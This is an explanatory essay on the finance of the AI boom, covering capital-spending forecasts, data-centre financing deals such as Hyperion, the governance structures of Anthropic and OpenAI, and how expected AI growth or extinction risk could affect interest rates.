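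Analysts' forecasts fit the moderate scenario best. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending levelling off at $1.1 to 1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, but the moderate scenario can sustain only $441 billion a year. In the model, spending stays above $1 trillion after 2030 only if there is another boom as large as the first.

### Interest rates and the equity premium

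According to the abstract, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. The detailed results show that the second figure applies only if AI becomes the entire economy. With risk aversion of 3 and a 4% yearly chance of a boom, Wachter and Wachter get:

| | Risk-free rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI boom possible | 3.63% | 0.39% |
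| Moderate | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In the most likely scenario, the premium rises by 0.16 points. The 7% long-run growth rate in the abstract depends on the same condition, because it is the AI sector's growth rate, and the whole economy grows that fast only once AI makes up nearly all of it.

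The premium rises because shares pay most in a boom, when people are already rich. The risk-free rate rises less than such fast growth would suggest because uncertainty leads people to save as a precaution. Wachter and Wachter add that yields on US government bonds could rise even less. Faster growth would make the government's debt easier to repay, and the lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase.

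The changes in this table are more reliable than the levels. Without AI, the model gives an equity premium of 0.39%, but Wachter and Wachter assume a premium of 5% when they infer the 4% chance of a boom from share prices.

### Other reasons to spend

Everything above depends on firms spending what their expected profits justify. When a listener on the call suggested that Wachter was assuming this from the start, Wachter replied, "That is absolutely true." Wachter defends the assumption by arguing that the largest US companies have allocated capital well over the past 20 years or so. Those companies could still have reasons to spend other than expected profits.

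Firms may invest heavily because they are racing rivals for the same profit. Suppose that $1 trillion of future profit will go to a single winner, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In Gordon Tullock's standard model of such contests, two firms would spend $250 billion each, or $500 billion in total. Five firms would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. Each of the five would still expect to make $40 billion, so the spending is rational. But the extra $300 billion comes from having more rivals, and an economist would be wrong to read it as a sign of better technology.

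Wachter and Wachter recognise this problem and repeat their calculation for each company, as if each expected to be the sole survivor. The factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied jump is large even for single firms. But a company that expects to take its rivals' customers needs more equipment even if its productivity stays the same, so a large factor doesn't necessarily mean that it expects a productivity jump. Amazon's factor of 2.0 is what we'd see if it only expected to double its share of an unchanged market, though the five companies can't all do that.

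A firm may also invest to protect its existing profit. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but growth in search revenue slowed to 12%, and Chittum reports fears that AI is taking business away from search. If Alphabet would otherwise lose $120 billion of existing profit, spending $100 billion to keep it makes sense, even though the company ends up no richer than before.

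Overconfidence is harder to measure, but in 2005 Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate identified overconfident chief executives by their reluctance to cash in options on their own companies' shares. These executives were especially likely to raise investment when their firms had plenty of cash. Spare cash could help explain the start of the AI build-out, but it explains 2026 less well. Over the past year, the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion, and they still plan to spend more in 2027. These companies could still be making a shared mistake, because they all see much the same forecasts and test results. Their errors would probably point in the same direction rather than cancel out.

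Executives may also have private motives. Running a bigger company brings status, and some executives have enough control to ignore shareholders who object. The Straits Times reports in *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) that Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, which would raise cash while protecting Mark Zuckerberg's control. But founders such as Zuckerberg also own so much stock that they would lose more than almost anyone from a wasteful project. Expecting a government rescue could distort decisions more, because a rescue would protect both executives and shareholders. In the first example above, a promise to cover the $20 million loss in the bad case would double the net present value of building now, from $9.1 million to $18.2 million. The model leaves out bailouts, and Wachter opposes them.

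Other motives, if they were strong, would make the true boom larger than 2.7. Managers may be too cautious or reluctant to change, and firms with market power build less to keep prices high. Nobody has measured which set of biases is larger, but racing and defensive spending are more plausible than timidity for companies increasing investment this fast, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

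Heavy spending on AI could lead to lasting growth even if the optimism behind it proves wrong. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that temporarily high valuations can fund AI capital that permanently changes the economy. The new capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, their saving lowers interest rates, and low rates help sustain the larger stock of capital. Unlike railways and fibre-optic cables, however, most of today's chips will not last until demand catches up, so a lasting effect would require owners to keep replacing them after the optimism had faded.

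Sales are a more direct test than spending. Wachter says the companies' productivity must reach 2.7 times its earlier level by 2030, and their earnings must rise by roughly as much. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud business grew 39.3% over the year to the third quarter, a pace that would multiply sales by 2.7 in three years. But profits can grow more slowly than sales, especially when the equipment needs replacing every four years. Some of the largest customers are also AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are spending partly because they expect the same boom.

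## How would firms finance the build-out, and who would control them?

A firm can pay for a data centre with past profits, by borrowing or by selling shares. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under strict conditions, the choice does not affect the firm's value. Yet Meta is paying about $5 billion extra to borrow in one way rather than another.

### When the mix doesn't matter

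Take a company whose only asset is a data centre, which will pay $150 million next year in a boom or $50 million in a slump. With the discount factors from the two-state example, a dollar paid only in the boom is worth 40 cents today, and a dollar paid only in the slump is worth 55 cents. The table shows what happens if the company promises its lenders nothing, $50 million or $100 million:

| Promised to lenders ($ million) | Lenders get in boom / slump | Shareholders get in boom / slump | Value of debt | Value of shares | Value of company |
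|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 150 / 50 | 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 47.5 | 40 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 0 | 67.5 | 20 | 87.5 |

Borrowing leaves the average cost of the company's money at 14.3%. Lenders accept an expected return of 5.3% on safe debt, while shareholders in the debt-free company want 14.3%. But once the company owes $50 million, its shareholders get nothing in a slump, so they want 25%. Investors also wouldn't pay more for the indebted company, because they could buy the debt-free one and borrow $47.5 million themselves.

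The proof assumes that there are no taxes, that bankruptcy costs nothing and that investors know as much as managers. Taxes favour debt in any industry, because companies can deduct interest from taxable profit. The other two assumptions fit the AI build-out less well.

In the last row, the company can't pay its lenders in full in a slump. If legal fees and a hurried sale of chips use up $20 million of the remaining $50 million, the company is worth $11 million less today. The chips would sell for even less if other AI companies were selling theirs too. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) compares loans against chips to aircraft leasing, but notes that chips go out of date much sooner than aircraft.

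Managers know more about their firm than investors do. Investors suspect that managers sell new shares when the price is too high, so investors offer less for those shares. This makes selling shares expensive, and firms therefore tend to use past profits first, then debt, and new shares last.

### Borrowing without appearing to borrow

The big technology companies first financed the build-out from their profits, but it has become too large for profits alone. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion. Announced and planned US projects could add up to a thousand times that capacity by 2032. Morgan Stanley, whose estimates Van Nieuwerburgh cites, expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed from 2025 to 2028. About $800 billion would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the bond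 market.

Bonds were the largest source of outside money at first. Large US technology companies sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. Most of these bonds run for more than five years, which is longer than many of the AI chips will stay useful.

Companies can also rent. A lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when it begins, so a firm can commit to years of rent before the debt appears there. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. The credit rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments across the largest cloud companies, including $660 billion off their balance sheets. AI developers sign such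 leases too. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

Oracle's customers help finance its data centres by paying in advance or supplying their own chips. Wachter and Wachter leave these arrangements out of Oracle's capital expenditure, so the reported figure understates how much equipment its data centres hold.

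Suppliers also help to finance their customers. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its shares in a concurrent private sale. Five of them sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google paid about $10 billion and the chipmaker AMD $2.5 billion. Both had already promised at least that much financing, so nearly half of the private sale was money that Anthropic could otherwise have drawn later. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay the rent on it, bought about $1 billion of shares.

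Supplier finance can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a customer's shares and the customer spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales but has no more cash than before, because it has swapped chips for shares.

### The Hyperion deal

Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a data centre of about two gigawatts that Meta is building for around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore pays for 90% of Hyperion, whereas Meta's own debt ratio was 25% at the end of 2025, with equity measured at book value.

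Lenders wanted steady rent until the debt matures in 2049, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if technology changed. They agreed on five leases of four years each, starting in 2029. If Meta leaves at a renewal date, the joint venture sells what Meta no longer wants, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed price. Meta will have to either keep paying rent or honour the guarantee, but accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet for now.

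Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, that adds up to more than $5 billion, which Meta will pay through higher rent. If Modigliani and Miller's conditions held, Meta would get nothing in return for this extra money.

Van Nieuwerburgh's explanation is that investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and that keeping its balance sheet light protects this valuation. This would work only if shareholders overlook obligations that Moody's has publicly added up. They may, but Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't estimate how much a light balance sheet adds to the valuation. Meta may also be paying for the right to leave, though the guarantee removes much of that right's value.

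### Who loses if demand disappoints?

Suppose Meta leaves Hyperion in 2033, when the joint venture still owes $25 billion, and the campus sells for $15 billion. Suppose also that Meta has guaranteed a price equal to the debt. These amounts, including the guaranteed price, are hypothetical. Blue Owl and Meta lose their stakes in the venture, Meta pays the missing $10 billion, and the lenders are repaid in full. The lenders lose money only if Meta can't pay. Meta's shareholders have therefore kept most of the risk of a project that appears to belong to someone else.

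Landlords without such a guarantee are more exposed. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, the building and its power supply cost $2.6 billion, and debt usually covers 70 to 80% of that. With 75% debt, a 40% fall in the site's value wipes out the landlord's $650 million of equity and costs the lenders $390 million, a fifth of their loan. The computing equipment costs another $5.6 billion. The big technology companies mostly buy it with their own money, so their shareholders bear the loss if it becomes obsolete.

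A shortfall could start with an AI developer. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March, so they rented much of their computing capacity through large cloud companies that lenders trust. If a developer stopped paying, the cloud company would still owe rent to its own landlords. It would probably move work into buildings it owns and let leases expire, so the landlords whose leases ended soonest would lose rent first. Suppliers that had invested in the developer would lose a customer while their shares in it fell in value.

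Some of these losses would reach people who own no AI shares, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out. Insurers invest in private credit, and banks provide credit lines to the companies that hold the data centres. The BIS researchers call such arrangements "shadow borrowing" and warn that they could spread trouble from one part of the financial system to another.

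It is hard to tell how large the losses would be or who would bear them. Many funds that lend to software companies disclose their loans, but Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* finds lending for AI infrastructure much harder to observe. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call the sector a systemic risk. Still, shares in listed data-centre landlords now tend to move about 1% when the stock market moves 1%, up from about 0.5% in earlier years. They now offer little protection to investors who bought them as a refuge from a market slump.

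### Why shareholders usually get the vote

In real companies, debt and shares differ in the powers they give investors as well as in what they pay. Shareholders elect the directors, while lenders gain power mainly when a company fails to pay. Modigliani and Miller's model includes only the difference in payments.

The usual case for giving shareholders the vote is that they are paid last. Contracts fix most of what a company owes its workers, suppliers and lenders. Shareholders get whatever remains, so they have the most to gain from good decisions. They also mostly want the same thing, which makes voting easier. And a bidder can buy up the shares and replace managers who waste money.

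This argument weakens when a company can do more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release an AI model that has a 99% chance of earning $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so on average they gain $9.8 billion from the release, while society as a whole loses $30.2 billion. Shareholders who cared only about this investment would vote to go ahead.

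Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public mission. Each also gives a body that has no ordinary shareholders the power to choose most or all of its directors.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 described two shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining three directors. Members of the public can buy ordinary shares, which together carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no vote on general matters.

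Issuing more stock can't dilute the Anthropic founders' share of the vote. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes, and their share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no end date.

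The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they hold about a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with around 2% of the profits and a majority of the general vote. They would then lose little money by putting safety before profit, but the same would be true if they ran the company badly.

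Unequal voting rights are common in technology. Of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. According to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, technology companies with more than one class since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on keeping control, so unequal voting rights may not have caused the difference.

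### OpenAI's foundation

A 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business. The campaign Not For Private Gain says that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but that others can also remove them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's, and The Decoder reports Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

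| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | The Foundation chooses all |
| Claim on profits of the body that chooses most directors | None | 26% |
| Large corporate investors | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Microsoft about 27% in October 2025 |
| Explicit power to stop a model's release | Unclear from the prospectus | The Foundation's safety committee |
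| Stock market | Listed in November 2026 | Filed confidentially in June 2026 |

OpenAI's rules are clearer about who can stop a dangerous release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, makes the first decision, and the safety committee can then block a model even if it passes the company's own tests. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which gives him some independence from the business.

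### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

These structures could protect safety by letting directors delay a profitable model without fear that shareholders will replace them. Under Anthropic's rules, a hostile bidder could buy every ordinary share and still not win a vote that the founders opposed.

The same rules leave outsiders with little recourse if the people in charge are wrong. Anthropic warns in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The Trust's existing members choose new ones, and the founders helped to select the first. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so it is only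 a limited check on the founders. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow AI development on its own, so freedom from shareholders may not make the company more cautious.

Legal control can also fail when a company depends on its staff and investors. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within four days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, but a board that tried to stop a release could face the same pressure.

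The need for capital might change the rules that govern AI firms. OpenAI said in June that some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked to modify its agreement with the attorneys general.

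Anthropic raised about $117 billion despite its structure, though investors might have paid more for shares with real voting power. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the sale at $131 billion. The combined $248 billion would be more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model. It also owes no interest on the new money because it sold shares. Borrowing $117 billion at Hyperion's rate would have cost $7.7 billion a year, even if Anthropic had nothing new to sell.

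## Should transformative AI raise interest rates?

Standard theory implies that interest rates will rise if people expect AI to make them rich or think it might kill everyone. In either case they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay higher rates. Hyperion's lenders will earn 6.58% a year until 2049. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year before then, they will probably regret locking in that rate, because the theory implies that new lenders could charge far more.

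### Building the formula

The price of a bond that is certain to pay one unit of consumption next year is the expected value of the discount factor, β × (consumption next year ÷ consumption today)^(−γ). A fall in that expected value lowers the bond's price and so raises the interest rate. Four things can change the discount factor.

The first is impatience. In an economy that isn't growing, the bond costs β, or e^(−ρ), where ρ measures impatience. If ρ is 1%, the price is 0.99 and the interest rate is about 1%.

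Next, suppose there is a yearly chance h of human extinction. If that happened, nobody would be left to collect the payment, so the price is multiplied by 1 − h, which is close to e^(−h) when h is small.

Growth also lowers the price. If consumption grows at a rate g, an extra unit next year is worth less, so the price is multiplied by e^(−γg), where γ is risk aversion. With 2% growth and a risk aversion of 2, the price falls by about 4%.

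Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates. Suppose consumption will either rise or fall by 10%, with even odds. With γ at 2, the discount factor is multiplied by 0.83 in the good case and by 1.23 in the bad one, which averages 1.03. People would pay 3% more for the bond because they fear the loss more than they value the gain, an effect called precautionary saving. If growth is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, uncertainty raises the bond's price by a factor of e^(½γ²σ²).

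Multiplying the four factors gives the price, and the interest rate is minus its logarithm:

r = ρ + h + γg − ½γ²σ²

With ρ at 1% and γ at 2:

| | Growth (g) | Extinction risk (h) | Uncertainty (σ) | Interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economy | 2% | 0 | 2% | 4.9% |
| AI boom | 10% | 0 | 2% | 20.9% |
| Extinction risk | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Very uncertain boom | 10% | 0 | 28.4% | 4.9% |

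Eight percentage points of extra growth add 16 points to the interest rate, and a 2% yearly risk of extinction adds two. For volatility to cancel the growth effect, the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to rise from 2% to about 28%. Consumption would then fall in more than one year out of three, even though average growth would be high.

The 4.9% in the first row is well above real rates in recent decades. This model has long predicted rates that are too high, so the changes between rows are more useful than the levels.

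Growth affects a bond's interest rate only if it comes before the bond matures. If everyone knew that growth would be 2% for twenty years and 10% for the following ten, the ten-year rate would stay at about 5% and the thirty-year rate would be about 10%.

Nobody knows whether the boom will come, and this uncertainty affects long bonds much more than year-to-year swings in growth do. Suppose growth over the next thirty years will average either 2% or 18%, with even odds. Expected growth is 10%, but the thirty-year interest rate is only 7.3%, compared with 21% if 10% growth were certain. If the boom comes, people will be so rich that the bond's payment will be worth almost nothing to them. The bond is therefore worth about half as much today as it would be if 2% growth were certain, which adds only 2.3 percentage points a year to its return over thirty years.

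### Disliking risk and disliking change

In the formula, γ measures both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike having less now and more later. These two preferences can differ. Someone might refuse to toss a coin for their salary but be quite happy to earn little at 25 and a lot at 50.

Economists therefore often use a second number, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, written ψ here. It is high when people willingly shift consumption from one year to another. If shocks to growth are independent from year to year, the interest rate becomes:

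r = ρ + h + g/ψ − ½(γ + γ/ψ − 1/ψ)σ²

This is the same as the earlier formula when ψ is 1/γ. For other values, the effect of growth can be much larger or smaller:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Willingness to shift consumption (ψ) | Effect of 8 points more growth | Yearly uncertainty that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | +80 points | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | +16 points | 28% |
| 2 | 1 | +8 points | 23% |
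| 2 | 2 | +4 points | 18% |
| 10 | 1.5 | +5.3 points | 8% |

Once ψ is set separately from risk aversion, risk aversion doesn't change the growth effect. In the last row, people dislike risk a lot but don't much mind waiting, so a fairly modest rise in uncertainty would cancel the boom's effect on interest rates.

Economists disagree about ψ by more than a factor of ten. One estimate, based on British homeowners' mortgage choices, is 0.1, while many asset pricing models use values above 1. The direction of growth's effect on interest rates is therefore fairly clear in theory, but its size is not.

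### What growth forecasts have done to rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to ask whether investors expected transformative AI. With ψ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. But the US thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong.

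The argument depends on whether faster expected growth raises interest rates. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link. One problem is that the real rate depends on expected inflation, which many of those studies estimated from past inflation. In September 2023, past US inflation was 3.7% but professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the usual method would have underestimated the real rate by one percentage point.

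A longer academic version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), avoids this problem in two ways. It uses bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from 14 countries, and it also takes ordinary bond yields from a much larger group of countries and subtracts forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions. Chow and colleagues removed an estimate of default risk from both. They then measured how far ten-year real rates moved when forecasts of ten-year growth rose by one percentage point:

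| Change measured over | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP forecast | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption forecast | Ordinary bonds: GDP forecast | Ordinary bonds: consumption forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

All twelve numbers are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. Their average is 0.53, so each additional percentage point of expected growth is associated with an interest rate about half a point higher. At that ratio, eight points of growth would add about four points to the interest rate, as in the row above with ψ at 2, which is far less than sixteen.

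However, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which the GDP forecast changed by more than half a point between surveys, so applying their estimate to an eight-point jump extrapolates far beyond their data. Errors in measuring growth expectations would also make the estimated effect smaller than the true one. Changes in growth forecasts explain at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other forces could account for much of the rest.

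These are also correlations. For example, a reform that attracted foreign investors could raise growth forecasts and separately change interest rates. Chow and colleagues planned to use announcements of new patents to isolate the effect of growth, but they were still working on that test in November 2023.

The June 2026 version, now titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, keeps their central prediction but with more exceptions. In the original post, they said that growth would raise rates in every mainstream model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the 2026 appendix lists models in which faster growth leaves rates flat or lowers them. In one group of these models, people care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. If AI makes everybody ten times richer, nobody moves ahead of anyone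 else, so people have no reason to save less.

### A race to own the machines

Chow and colleagues argue that rates rise because people want to save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) shows that rates can also rise while people save much more. In Maresca's model, AI eventually takes over all human work, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Richer households get control of more of it, so everyone saves to be richer when it arrives.

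A parameter, λ, sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, each household receives an AI worker that replaces its own lost income. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than the others gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 4, it gets 46% more. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when the AI arrives. For the arrival date, Maresca used forecasts from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus, a public forecasting site that put more weight on the next few years. The interest rates in the model's first year, long before most people expect the AI, are:

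| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

The first row shows the growth effect alone, and the further increases in the other rows come from the race. A modest link between wealth and AI income triples the one-year rate, and a stronger link raises it only slightly more.

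The race also pushes the interest rate above the return on capital. Suppose $100 of machinery earns $3 a year and also gives its owner a claim on future AI income worth $7 a year. Nobody would lend $100 for less than $10 a year, because a lender gives up both the earnings and the claim. As households save more and buy more machinery, the $3 shrinks, but the interest rate can stay high.

This saving does not benefit the households as a group. They are identical in the model, so they all save the same amount and end up with equal shares of AI labour, after consuming less for years. They start by saving about 80% of the economy's output. Without the race, they would consume more than the economy produced for the first five to twelve years, by letting equipment wear out. Maresca accepts that 80% is extreme and expects borrowing limits and differing beliefs to reduce it.

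The result depends even more on a less obvious assumption, that only capital, and not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If bonds counted equally, lenders would give up none of that share by lending, and the same race would lower interest rates along with the return on machinery. In practice, someone with $1 million of government bonds could sell them and buy AI shares when the breakthrough came, but the shares would probably cost much more by then. Bonds would therefore count for something, though less than shares bought earlier, so the true effect should be smaller than in the table.

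### Whose consumption grows?

A year later, Maresca found the opposite. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

The change comes from dropping the assumption that all households are alike. In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and may expect their wages to lose value. The formula then depends on their own consumption growth. If ρ is 1% and γ is 2, and they expect to consume half a percent less each year, the interest rate is zero, however fast total consumption grows. This could help explain why US bond yields have tended to fall around major AI releases.

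Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality in their 2023 post and gave two replies. The first was that wealthy investors have more influence on prices, so even if only a small elite expects to get rich, its wish to spend early will push rates up. The second was that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting everyone.

The first reply works only if the future winners can borrow against their expected fortunes. A founder with listed shares can do so, but someone who expects to start a successful AI company in 2035 can't. If the winners can't borrow, the interest rate depends on the household that most wants to save. Chow and colleagues' academic paper includes a model of this kind, in which the rate is lower when that household's income is riskier. More growth still raises the rate in that model if personal risks stay the same, but AI that threatened people's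 jobs would increase those risks along with growth.

On the second reply, growth can be very unequal at rates well below 30%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth is about 15% and nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital.

### Where would the savings go?

Even if the people who gain from AI can borrow, they may prefer to save, as in Caballero's account of the AI boom. If AI gave owners another $1 trillion a year and they saved 80% of it, they would have $800 billion more a year to lend or invest.

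But building AI also requires capital. The five largest builders plan to spend roughly that amount on equipment and data centres in 2026, and further gains in AI would give firms more reason to build. Interest rates would rise if the demand for capital grew faster than the owners' saving. Demand might even fall for a while if good news about future technology led firms to delay investment.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?", describe a split at the Federal Reserve over AI and the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances had passed. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, because firms will need more capital and households that expect higher wages will save less. He has already raised his own estimate slightly. Fed chair Kevin Warsh and former governor Stephen Miran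 think AI will expand what the economy can produce so much that the Fed can keep rates lower without causing inflation.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. If AI makes workers more productive before people expect to be richer, supply grows faster than spending, and rates have to fall to keep everyone employed. If people expect the gains first, they spend before the extra goods exist, and rates have to rise. Warsh and Miran could be right about the next few years even if Barr is right about the next twenty. Their argument is weaker for a thirty-year bond, because spending has time to catch up with supply.

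### Better goods

Growth may also bring things that money can't buy today. Nicholas Decker, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), gives the example of television, which became cheaper and much better. If goods improve a lot while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more happiness in the future than it does now, and people should save more.

Suppose people expect to be twice as rich in twenty years. If γ is 2, an extra dollar then would normally be worth a quarter as much to them as an extra dollar today. If new goods made each dollar four times as useful, the two effects would cancel and growth would not raise the interest rate. Chow and colleagues accept that this could happen, and cite a model by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become.

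The new goods would have to be expensive, however. If a pill that prevented dementia cost $50, almost everyone would buy it, and an extra dollar would still go on something less important. If it cost $500,000, people would have a strong reason to save for it. AI that makes most things cheap would produce more goods like the $50 pill, although treatments that depend on scarce land, materials or human attention could still be expensive.

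Past growth also brought many new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, yet Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher when growth forecasts are higher. The objection holds only if AI brings better goods faster, relative to income, than earlier technologies did.

### Would people spend more if they feared extinction?

Few people who worry about AI seem to have spent all their savings, which is consistent with the theory at moderate levels of risk. At a fixed interest rate, with γ at 2, a 2% yearly risk of extinction would lead people to consume more now and plan for their consumption to grow one percentage point a year more slowly. They would still need savings because they would have a 98% chance of surviving each year.

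The best evidence comes from people who came to expect a longer or shorter life. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. An experiment there corrected people's overly gloomy beliefs about how long they would live, and they invested more in farming and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results fit the theory, though an individual's death, unlike human extinction, leaves heirs and lenders alive.

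Evidence about shared dangers is much weaker. Chow and colleagues reported in a post that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but their later paper says that most of the survey evidence shows the opposite.

The nuclear case also differs because many people would survive, and a disaster with survivors makes safe savings more valuable. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance that consumption halves, but nobody dies and the government still pays its debts. With γ at 2, an extra unit of consumption would be worth four times as much after the disaster, and the interest rate would fall by almost six points. The same chance of extinction would raise the rate by two points. A 0.7% chance of the survivable disaster is therefore enough to cancel a 2% chance of extinction, so investors could be very worried about AI without any effect on interest rates.

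### When a dollar is worth nothing

The usual formula for the discount factor breaks down at zero consumption. Andrews and Farboodi therefore set the factor to zero after extinction, since no living investor values a payment that arrives after everyone has died. They also set it to zero in an economy so abundant that everyone has everything they want, because another dollar would make no difference to anyone.

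The discount factor could be zero after extinction or under complete abundance. Finance textbooks normally rule this out because an asset that paid only in such a state would be free, and investors would want unlimited amounts of it. But nobody could collect the payoff after extinction, and nobody would care about it under complete abundance, so investors wouldn't want the asset even for free.

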